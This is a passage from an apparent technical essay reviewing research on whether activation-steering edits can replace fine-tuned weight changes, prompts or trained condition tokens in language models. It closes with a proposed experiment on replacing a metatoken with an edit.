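Akar also converted text back into a vector, which is the direction porby's conjecture requires. He measured how each fitted text had shifted the activations at four layers, removed the text, and added the shift as a steering vector at the same positions. With each prompt's own shift, 50% of the answers were in German, or 63.3% at double strength. The average of all 30 shifts produced 66.7% at normal strength and 80% at double strength, still below the 86.7% for the texts themselves. One likely reason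 is that the edit covers only a few positions just before the response. When the text is present, every word of the response can attend to it directly, and the vector doesn't replace any of that attention.

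## Mathematical results on conditions stored in the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which act on every token of every text, so a fine-tuned tendency has no token of its own for later tokens to attend to. An edit therefore has to reproduce the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text.

### Training a bias

Most of a model's weights belong to linear steps, which turn an input vector x into Wx + c. The vector c, called the *bias*, is the same for every input. If a developer trains only c and it becomes c + v, the step produces Wx + c + v on every input. Constant steering with v at the same point produces the same result.

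*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this identity to write steering and fine-tuning as one formula. A general update changes the output by ΔWx + Δc. A LoRA changes it by BAx, where A and B are two thin matrices, and a steering vector changes it by Δc alone. For a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full matrix update has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536 and a steering vector has 4,096. The identity also covers the many recent models that have no biases, because adding a bias of zero doesn't change a model's output.

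The identity holds only at the point where the bias is added. Later operations usually turn a constant change into one that depends on the input. For example, if the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, adding 2 beforehand raises the result by 2 when the number was 1, but leaves it at zero when the number was −5.

If training has stored a condition entirely in biases, a matching edit exists, and anyone with the weights from before and after training can find it by subtraction. But that edit is the same change that training made to the biases. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors of this kind, one per layer, to improve mathematical reasoning, and it took reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers) to find them.

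### When a rank-one update is a steering vector

Ordinary fine-tuning changes W as well. The simplest such change is the rank-one update W + baᵀ, which adds (a · x)b to the output. The vector b sets the direction, and the product a · x sets the strength. A LoRA of rank r adds r terms of this form. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each term as conditional steering. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

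Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2).

| Input x | Strength a · x | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (1, −5) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (3, 3) | 3 | (0, 6) |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | (0, −2) |

For the inputs (1, 3) and (1, −5), the fixed vector (0, 2) equals the update, because the inputs differ only in the second coordinate, where a is zero. For (1, 3) and (3, 3), the best fixed vector is the average shift, (0, 4), which is too large by 2 on the first input and too small by 2 on the second. For (1, 3) and (−1, 3), the average shift is zero, so constant steering would do nothing, although the update changes both outputs.

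In general, the best fixed vector leaves an average squared error of Var(a · x)‖b‖². As a fraction of the average squared shift, this error is the variance of the strength a · x divided by the sum of its variance and squared mean. Strengths of 1 and 3 leave 20% unexplained, while strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 leave about 1%. So whether a rank-one update amounts to constant steering depends on the texts as well as the update. Language models tend to have a few directions in which activations are large and nearly the same on every input. If a points along one of them, the update is almost a constant vector.

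Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRAs trained on several tasks add vectors that almost all lie along one line. The vectors may still vary, because the measure of alignment ignores their length and sign. It would give a perfect score even to the shifts (0, 2) and (0, −2).

A token-specific edit can always reproduce a weight change ΔW exactly, by computing ΔWx for each input x and adding it to the output. This only moves the trained numbers elsewhere, as does storing a condition's keys and values. Replacing changes in many matrices with one small edit per layer is harder.

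### A gated MLP under a weight change and an activation change

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, approach this problem through the *gated MLP*, the kind that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. It takes an activation h and computes

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), with output W_d m.

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor φ(W_g h) acts as a gate that passes some entries of W_u h and suppresses others.

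Adila and colleagues compare two small changes, keeping only the terms proportional to the size of the change. This is called a *first-order expansion*. If an edit moves the input from h to h + Δh, the output changes by about

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by about

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d m.

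The bracketed expressions have the same form, with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh. An edit before the MLP has no term corresponding to the last one, ΔW_d m, because it leaves W_d unchanged.

An example with single numbers shows how the missing term affects an edit. Let φ leave positive numbers unchanged, and let W_g = 1, W_u = 3 and W_d = 0.5. For h = 2, m is 2 × 6 = 12 and the output is 6. Raising W_d by 0.05 adds 0.6 to the output. An edit that raises the input by 0.1 also adds 0.6 to first order (0.615 exactly), so it makes up for the missing term at this input. For h = 4, m is 48, and the weight change adds 2.4 while the same edit adds only about 1.2. No constant edit matches the weight change at both inputs, but the token-specific edit 0.05h does to first order.

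To first order, Δh changes the full-sized MLP's output by Δh multiplied by a square matrix that depends on h. Wherever that matrix is invertible, some Δh also produces the missing term, but that Δh may be a complicated function of h. Adila and colleagues take the simpler approach of putting the edit after the MLP, where it can add ΔW_d m directly.

### The oracle shift and the place of the edit

An edit to the MLP's output can still miss fine-tuning's changes to attention, because attention's output also bypasses the MLP through the skip connection. Adila and colleagues therefore edit the residual stream after the whole layer, when it includes both the attention and MLP outputs. In a Llama model on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank task, they found that the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the whole layer's. This supports their choice only indirectly, because it compares the sizes of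 the outputs, not how much fine-tuning changed each part.

To analyse what an edit at this place can do, they define the *oracle shift* as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's activation on the same text:

δ_oracle = h_FT − h_base.

Adding the oracle shift, like pasting in recorded activations, gives a state match but doesn't replace the training. Adila and colleagues use the oracle shift as a target when they analyze each layer. If a nearly linear function of the base model's activation can reproduce the shift at every layer, then edits of that kind are at least as expressive as fine-tuning.

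Editing after the whole layer has a cost, which is that the edit sees only the sum of the MLP's output and the rest of the stream. Suppose the MLP's output is 1 on text A and −1 on text B, and the rest of the stream is −1 on A and 1 on B. Both sums are zero, so an edit there cannot treat the two texts differently, although an edit to the MLP's output could. Adila and colleagues prove a formula for how closely the best linear edit after the layer can copy a linear edit to the MLP's output. Its relative squared error is

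Σ (σ_i² / Σ σ_j²) sin² θ_i.

Each σ_i measures how much of the desired change follows one pattern across the example texts, and θ_i is the angle between that pattern and the patterns in the sum. The error is zero if the sum contains every pattern in the desired change. They expect the error to be small when texts that are similar before the MLP remain similar after it.

### What weight changes and linear edits can each express

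A linear edit cannot copy every weight change, even when it is applied after the layer. Let x be the stream that enters the MLP and F(x) the vector that the MLP computes from x before multiplying by W_d, so the layer outputs x + W_d F(x). Fine-tuning W_d changes only the contribution of F(x), whereas a linear edit after the layer transforms the whole sum. Adila and colleagues prove that neither method alone can produce arbitrary combinations of x and F(x), but that both together can produce almost any.

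For example, let x be a single number, let F(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and let W_d = 1. The base model gives 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. If fine-tuning sets W_d to 0, the outputs become 2 and −2. A linear edit cannot reproduce this change because it multiplies both outputs by the same factor, and the first needs 0.5 while the second needs 1. Changing W_d cannot reproduce every linear edit either. An edit that halves both outputs gives 2 and −1, but the output for x = −2 stays at −2 for any W_d because F(−2) is zero.

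This proposition covers only linear edits, with the function F held fixed. In this example, a non-linear edit that halves positive outputs and leaves negative ones alone would copy the fine-tuned model exactly. For porby's conjecture, the proposition means that some conditions stored in the weights have no matching linear edit after the layer, though more complicated edits might still match them.

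### Comparison with full fine-tuning

In the experiments, Adila and colleagues trained an edit of the form

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

after every layer. W₁ reduces the activation to r numbers and W₂ turns these back into a full-sized vector. In the main tests r is 8 and φ is left out, so the edit adds eight fixed directions, each at a strength that depends on h. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, which makes 524,288 trained numbers, or about 0.04% of the model.

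The edits were trained by gradient descent on six tasks and compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and ReFT, an earlier method that also trains low-rank edits to activations. LoRA had roughly ten times as many trained parameters as the edits. The table gives differences in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Task or average | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
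| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Winogrande (choosing the right word for a blank) | +1.9 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | −0.7 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| AQuA (algebra questions) | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| Average for the edit | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
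| Average for LoRA | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Average for ReFT | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

On the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the edit beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 0.8 on Winogrande and 1.9 on ListOps, but scored 0.6 points lower on GSM8K. Adila and colleagues report an average gap of 0.2 to 0.9 percent across models.

Some of these close results are not very informative. Guessing on Winogrande gives about 50%, and full fine-tuning brought Gemma only to 51.4%, so almost any method would have come close. ListOps is more informative. On Llama-3.2-1B, full fine-tuning scored 66.2%, the edit 65.4%, LoRA 60.0% and ReFT 49.3%. Full fine-tuning was run only once, while the other figures are averages of five runs, so its random variation is unknown and a gap of 0.2 points may be due to chance.

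Adila and colleagues also tested constant steering directly by training a single constant vector after each layer. The average gap to full fine-tuning grew to 2.6 points on Llama-3.2-1B, 4.7 on Gemma, 3.4 on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. On BoolQ and Winogrande, the constant vectors matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. On ListOps with Qwen, they scored 65.3%, against 74.0% for the rank-8 edit and 77.1% for full fine-tuning. A rank-one edit scored 63.6%, so letting the strength of one direction vary with the input was not enough. Constant vectors may suffice for some trained behaviours, but tasks like ListOps seem to need several directions that respond to the input.

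Two further tests used instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. After instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model's answers won 11.49% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's. The rank-16 edit won 11.00%, its non-linear version 11.34%, and LoRA at best 10.52%. With standard errors of about half a point, the edits and full fine-tuning are indistinguishable. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear edit and to 81.5% with LoRA. This test did not include full fine-tuning. The model had already been trained in reasoning, so much of the gain may come from learning to format its answers or finish in time.

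Adila and colleagues tested the proposition about expressiveness by training a LoRA and an edit together. Without a constraint, the two learned much the same output directions, and combining them helped little. When the directions were forced to be perpendicular, the combination was the best method in three of nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied for best in two more. This only weakly supports the idea that weight changes and edits do different things in practice.

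### What the experiments support

These results make it plausible that small activation edits can score as well as fine-tuning, but they are evidence only of matching behaviour on fairly narrow tests. Adila and colleagues trained the edits on the task data, as one would train a LoRA, not to match the fine-tuned model. They did not report how close the resulting activations came to the oracle shift.

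For the same reason, the experiments are evidence about whether a suitable edit exists, not about whether it can be derived from a condition with little computation. Finding each edit took labelled examples and gradient descent through the whole model. Training only 0.04% of the parameters saves memory and storage, but it still requires running the training texts through the model and passing gradients back through its layers.

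The theory is also reliable only for small changes, because it uses a first-order expansion. In the single-number MLP above, raising the input by 1 instead of 0.1 adds 7.5 to the output, while the expansion predicts 6. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence is local and may fail for large updates. They are somewhat reassured by a test on Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in which non-linear edits did about as well as linear ones from 1.7 billion parameters up. But an edit can be linear in h and still be large, so this test doesn't show that the changes were small enough for the expansion to be reliable.

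### Reading a vector off a trained update

If the fine-tuned model already exists, the way to get a constant edit that takes the least compute is to average the oracle shift over many inputs. Meral and colleagues tried this on image generators. They measured the shift at each layer in order, with the vectors for earlier layers already in place, to avoid counting the same change twice. On six models, the averaged shifts recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Constant vectors fitted by gradient descent to the tuned models' outputs recovered 90% to 96%, so good constant edits existed for these models, but averaging often missed them. Language models may behave differently.

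In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compute the steering vector directly from the weight update. They multiply the update ΔW by a strength s, so the model's weights are W + sΔW, and calculate how fast an activation changes as s rises from zero. This gives one vector per text, and they average these vectors over many texts to get the steering vector.

Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on the method's two errors. First, the activation may not move in a straight line as s grows, which causes an error of at most a constant times s². Second, the vectors may differ between texts. Their average squared distance from their mean is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between activations in the sample and Q is the fastest rate at which the vector changes with the activation. A constant vector therefore approximates a weight update well if the model responds to the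 update almost linearly and in almost the same way on every text.

Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three language models, using LoRAs for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination. Vectors read off the LoRAs and added at one layer produced the intended style 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method tested. The LoRAs themselves, which acted at every layer, produced it 78.2% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the difference in the number of layers rather than from converting the LoRAs to vectors. The method also requires fine-tuning first, which Kunda and colleagues list as a practical limitation.

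## Experiments that replace a prompt or a learned token with an edit

In most experiments on this question, a researcher runs a model with a condition in the context, records the activation shift, then replaces the condition with an edit and compares the edited model with the conditioned one on new inputs. The runs used to measure the shift, with and without the condition, must process the same text, because otherwise the shift mixes the effect of the condition with the effect of different words. Researchers usually have the conditioned model write a response, then run the model over that response twice, once with the condition in front and once without it.

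Judging the edit requires three scores. Suppose a model follows an instruction on 10% of new inputs without being given it, on 90% with the instruction in the prompt, and on 70% with the edit instead. The edit has recovered (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 75% of the instruction's effect. An edit that reached 98% would overshoot the instruction's effect.

The main experiments replace ordinary prompts or worked examples with activation edits. These prompts and examples affect the model through its general training on text rather than through training on a dedicated token, so they are only proxies for the metatokens in porby's conjecture.

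### Function vectors and task vectors

Two papers from October 2023, a month before porby's comments, replaced worked examples with a vector. Given "big → small, wet → dry, early →", a language model usually continues with "late" without being told that the task is to give opposites. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that models often compress such examples into a single *task vector*, which the rest of the computation applies to the new word. To test this, a researcher records the middle-layer activation at the last arrow and writes it over the activation at the arrow in a prompt without examples ("early →"). The model then often gives the opposite.

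*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar object, the *function vector*, which combines the effects of several attention heads. Adding it at a late layer does almost nothing, so its effect seems to depend on the layers above. It also does more than make a certain set of words more likely. The paper concludes that these vectors are references to functions, which is close to porby's idea of a token that points to instructions stored in the weights.

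*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with examples in the prompt, and better than with neither. This tests whether the model's behaviour matches in the two cases, usually on one-token answers. Work since 2025 has shown where the match fails.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks. They extracted each vector from a prompt that ended in a dummy question, so that the vector couldn't contain the answer to the test question. On 12 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, and they recovered a fairly constant fraction of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples themselves. The other two tasks were counting the colours and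 the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved a lot at counting as they saw more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy at every model size. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a running state. Either the model never condenses that process into one token's activation, or inserting the activation fails to restart it.

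They also trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the activations at different tokens. The classifiers worked throughout the prompt, but inserting the activation from most tokens into a prompt without examples did not make the model perform the task. The main exception was the colon just before an answer. This matters for porby's plan, which begins by reading what a condition means from the model's features, because an activation can show which condition is present without being enough to reproduce its effect.

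Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single worked example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, which use linear attention, the model can learn only a rank-one mapping from a single example. For instance, the two examples (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0) together determine a task that swaps two items. Blending them equally gives (1, 1) → (1, 1), from which the model would answer (1, 1) to either input, leaving the two possible answers tied. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve, and confirmed this in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that also contained examples consistently improved performance across a range of tasks.

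The successful experiments cover a narrow kind of task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used tasks that are easy to infer from the examples and need only one token of output. porby's metatokens were meant to affect whole conversations, in which the model has to stay in character for hundreds of tokens.

### A prompt as a token-specific edit

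*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to test porby's conjecture, though it uses prompts instead of trained tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as an edit that the model makes to its own activations. The edit at each response token is the activation shift that the prompt causes there, and they ask how simple a formula can be and still reproduce this shift.

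Constant steering at one layer would reproduce the accumulated effect of the prompt up to that layer if two assumptions held:

- the shifts at all tokens lie along a single direction;
- they all have the same size.

The second assumption is false. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that asks for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) causes large shifts at some tokens and hardly any at others. The shifts are larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation for other traits and models. The prompt's influence also varies with depth. Layers that add to it at many tokens alternate with layers that add almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

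They therefore keep the first assumption and replace the second with a weaker one, that the size of the shift can be predicted from the activation before the edit. The result is what they call a *Prompt Steering Replacement* (PSR) model:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v.

Here v is the steering vector, w and b are learned parameters that set the strength at each token, and α is an overall strength. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −0.5 at another, the edit adds 2αv at the first and nothing at the second. A condition token shifts an attention head's output by w(u − o), where w in this expression is the share of attention that the condition gets. The PSR formula accounts for how attention varies with the activation, but not for how o changes the direction of the shift.

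To train a PSR model, Heyman and Vandeputte generate responses with the prompted model, discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait, and fit v, w and b by gradient descent. They compare two objectives. The first targets a state match by minimising the squared difference between the edited and prompted activations at the edited layer and every later one. The second maximises the probability of the prompted response under the edited model without constraining the activations, which is closer to targeting an output match. They apply the edit at either one layer or all layers, with separate parameters for each layer.

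The persona tests covered the traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", using 20 questions per trait for training and 20 others for evaluation. A judge model scored how strongly the responses showed the trait. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so the table compares the methods at the level of coherence that prompting reaches. All the edits except the difference in means use the objective based on activations.

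| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, one layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant steering, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant steering, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helped by 9 to 25 points at a single layer. Applying constant steering at all layers instead of one helped more, by 35 to 41 points, and varying the strength then had almost no further advantage. However, constant steering at all layers was more prone to overshooting. On these traits, a constant edit at every layer can roughly match the prompt, but the standard difference-in-means edit at one layer falls far short.

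The AxBench benchmark tests steering on 500 concepts per model and gives an overall score from 0 to 2. The PSR model at all layers scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075. The gain came from responses that expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they also answered the question noticeably less well. No single-layer edit reached the prompt's score on either model.

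Prompting did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the format of its response. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no edit | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant steering, one layer, fitted to outputs | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
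| PSR, one layer, fitted to outputs | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers, fitted to outputs | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| PSR, all layers, fitted to activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the best edit recovered about 81% of the instruction's effect. Constant steering at one layer recovered almost nothing on three of the four models, so varying the edit between tokens made a large difference here, unlike for the personas. Part of the remaining gap to prompting arises because Heyman and Vandeputte trained one edit per type of instruction. Five of the twelve types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, which a single edit can't express. Without those five types, the PSR model at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models.

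For several instruction types, the error in the activations barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that edits along one direction cannot reproduce what the prompt does there. Fitting the outputs usually worked better, presumably because it let the edit produce the behaviour in another way. In these cases, a simple edit comes close to a behaviour match but not to a state match.

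They also directly measured how closely the edit reproduced the prompt's effect on activations, which few studies do. At each layer, they divided the length of the difference between the prompt's shift and the edit's shift by the length of the prompt's shift. If the prompt moves an activation by (3, 4) and the edit moves it by (3, 1), the difference is (0, 3) and the relative error is 3/5 = 0.6. Making no edit gives an error of 1. They calculated the same error between two different wordings of an instruction to be sycophantic. On questions not seen in training, the all-layer PSR model had a lower error than the reworded prompt from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards.

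Adding a constant vector raises the error above 1 at the edited layer, so the activations there are further from the prompted ones than they would be with no edit. A few layers later, the error falls below 1, and the pattern of strong and weak shifts begins to resemble the prompt's. The later layers therefore partly convert the constant shift into one that depends on context, as they must if the pointer argument is right.

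These results make it plausible that a matching edit exists for many prompts about personality and style. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone can find that edit with little compute. Each PSR model required the prompt, a set of responses sampled with it, and a run of gradient descent. Distilling the prompt into a metatoken, as porby proposed, requires the same three things.

### Editing only the first few tokens

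Heyman and Vandeputte edited every response token. Zhu and Zhu, whose theorems compare a prompt token with an edit at a single attention head, also tested how much steering remains when they edit only a few tokens. Their *Prefix Steering* method adds a vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few, and then lets the model continue unedited.

They used four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B) and five tasks. In three tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment or be polite. In the other two, it solved mathematical problems and had to state its final answer either in a box or in plain text. For the first three tasks, they measured how much capability the model lost on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For the other two, they measured capability by how many problems the model solved correctly. They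 used a separate set of examples to choose the edit's layer and strength, selecting those that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's capability.

The formatting tasks follow the common design closely. Zhu and Zhu measured the activation at the last prompt token on 50 problems, with and without the formatting instruction, and averaged the differences to get the prompt's mean activation shift. They then dropped the instruction, added the mean shift and tested the model on 400 other problems. The vectors for the other three tasks came from collections of contrasting sentences, so they don't correspond to any particular prompt.

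Across models and tasks, editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control that editing every token gave, and reduced the model's capability less. Editing five tokens generally gave stronger control than editing one, but reduced capability somewhat more. In some cases, editing throughout the response gave the strongest control. On OLMo 3 7B, short edits were also competitive with schedules that gradually weaken the steering and with methods that adjust its strength at each token.

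How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use a box fits that tendency, whereas an instruction to use plain text has to overcome it. Steering works better than the prompt for plain-text answers, but because its effect is stronger, it does not reproduce the prompt's effect.

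Zhu and Zhu give two possible explanations for how an edit at one token can affect the format of an answer that comes hundreds of tokens later, but their experiments don't distinguish them. The edit may alter an internal state that persists because later tokens can attend to the edited one, or it may change the first words of the response, which then guide the rest. In one of their examples, the edited model begins its response to a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry" and continues with a refusal, as any model probably would after that word. Forcing the edited and unedited models to begin with the same words would distinguish the two explanations.

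If the effect travels through attention, editing one token is structurally closer to a metatoken than steering throughout the response is. A one-token edit and a metatoken each introduce the change at one place, and it affects later tokens to the extent that they attend to that place. If the effect travels through the first words, a metatoken and a brief edit could behave alike in short tests but differently whenever the conversation takes an unexpected turn.

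### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of why prompts and edits can be interchangeable. They describe a model as estimating the probability that a concept applies, for example that the speaker in the conversation is a psychopath. Write c for the concept, c′ for its absence and x for the examples in the context. By Bayes' rule,

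log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The left side is the log odds of the concept after the examples. The first term on the right is the *prior*, the log odds before any examples, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples add to the evidence while steering changes the prior.

They assume that each further example counts for a little less than the one before, as earlier studies of long prompts had found, and that adding a multiple of a steering vector changes the log odds by a proportional amount, whatever the text. With N examples and steering strength m, this gives

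log odds = am + b + γNᵏ,

where b is the model's prior without steering, a measures how effective the vector is, and γ and k describe how fast the evidence grows (k is less than 1). The probability of a response that fits the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering, four examples give log odds of −6 + 1.5 × 2 = −3, or a probability of about 5%. Sixteen examples give log odds of 0, or a probability of 50%, and 64 examples give a probability of more than 99%. Steering with m = 1 moves the 50% point from 16 examples to about 7, and steering with m = −1 moves it to about 28. With no examples, m = 3 gives a probability of 50%, so on this measure an edit of strength 3 replaces 16 examples.

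Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and narcissism. In each test, the model saw between 0 and 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, then answered a new yes/no question. They fitted the equation's four numbers separately for each persona and model, and checked its predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 on the three smaller models. It did somewhat worse (0.87) for traits that models already tend to show.

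Four numbers that predict hundreds of measurements are good evidence that examples and steering combine in a simple way. The equation breaks down in several places, however:

- Strong steering drives the answers towards 50%, even after many examples. For some personas the equation holds only for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, for others up to about 3 in either direction.
- Steering usually works at only one layer or a few, and for some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.
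- The theory covers a choice between a concept and its absence. One of their tests used three possible answers, but it still steered between two ways of labelling them.

The equation also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples and questions. A constant edit could have the right average effect and still be wrong on most individual questions, just as the mean of two activation shifts can match neither. Mishra and colleagues found that long prompts and steering vectors lead to similar behaviour through different internal states. The equation is consistent with this finding because it only requires the two to have the same effect on the log odds of the concept, and the rest of the activation can differ.

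The "good" token affects a word differently from one sentence to the next. A constant change in a concept's log odds can do the same, because it isn't a constant change for each word.

### Vectors that force a chosen sentence

Some of the earliest work on steering vectors shows why we can't safely conclude that an edit works the same way as a prompt just because both produce the same output.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence word for word without changing its weights. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible when the vector was added to the activations. They tested sentences of up to 128 tokens from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and scored the overlap between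 the output and the target from 0 to 100. Adding the vector once, at the first token and in the sixth of twelve layers, gave a score of 99.8. Adding it at every token gave 34 at the embedding stage and 7 just before the output.

One vector at one token can therefore determine an entire sentence, which means that an edit fitted to known outputs may simply be storing them. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes an earlier test of this possibility on an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The targets were random strings of tokens, which have no structure for the model to exploit, yet the vectors reproduced strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. With a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, a 28-token string contains about 400 bits of information, and nearly all of it must have come from the vector.

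The same experiments also provide evidence that the vectors do more than store text. The LSTM reproduced ordinary sentences more easily than random strings of the same length, and *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) concludes that the vectors use what the model has learned about language. In GPT-2, Subramani and colleagues subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones. Adding 1.5 times the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the output to "the desserts were very tasty". This would not happen if the vectors were arbitrary codes for sentences. The vectors probably both store text and use what the model has learned, but the output alone does not show how much they do of each.

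The output also doesn't determine the vector, even when it matches the target sentence perfectly. Gradient descent from eight random starting points found eight vectors for the same sentence that were close to each other but not identical. For 63 of 64 sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. To convincingly replace a condition, an edit has to work on inputs that weren't used to fit it, which the sentence-forcing vectors were never meant to do.

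### The direct test with a metatoken

None of these experiments trains a condition token and then replaces it. The test would not be hard to run, because it combines conditional training with methods that Heyman and Vandeputte have already used on prompts:

1. Fine-tune a model on text with "good" and "bad" tokens. Do this twice, with different random starting embeddings for the tokens and the training text in a different order.
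2. Let the first model write continuations of many texts after its "good" token, and run it over each continuation with and without the token, keeping the position numbers the same. Record the activation shift at every token and layer.
3. Drop the token and fit edits of increasing complexity on part of the data. Begin with the mean shift at one layer, then the mean shift at every layer, a token-specific strength along one direction, and finally several directions.
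4. On new texts, compare the edited model with the conditioned one by the relative error of the activations, the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, and the scores on a test of behaviour.

The second trained model provides a sensible standard for "equivalent". Two training runs on the same tags never give exactly the same model, so an edit shouldn't have to match the token more closely than another training run does. Suppose the average divergence per generated token from the first model with its token is 0.20 for the first model without the token, 0.02 for the second model with its own token, and 0.03 for the edit. The edit would have removed 85% of the divergence and would match the first model nearly as well as the retrained model does. An edit with a divergence of 0.10 would have removed only half, but might still pass a toxicity test.

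A second version of the test should distill a long prompt into one new token, which is porby's own kind of metatoken, and then try to replace that token with an edit. It would be useful to train only the token's embedding in one model and both the embedding and the weights in another, since only the second model can develop new mechanisms that an edit would have to trigger.

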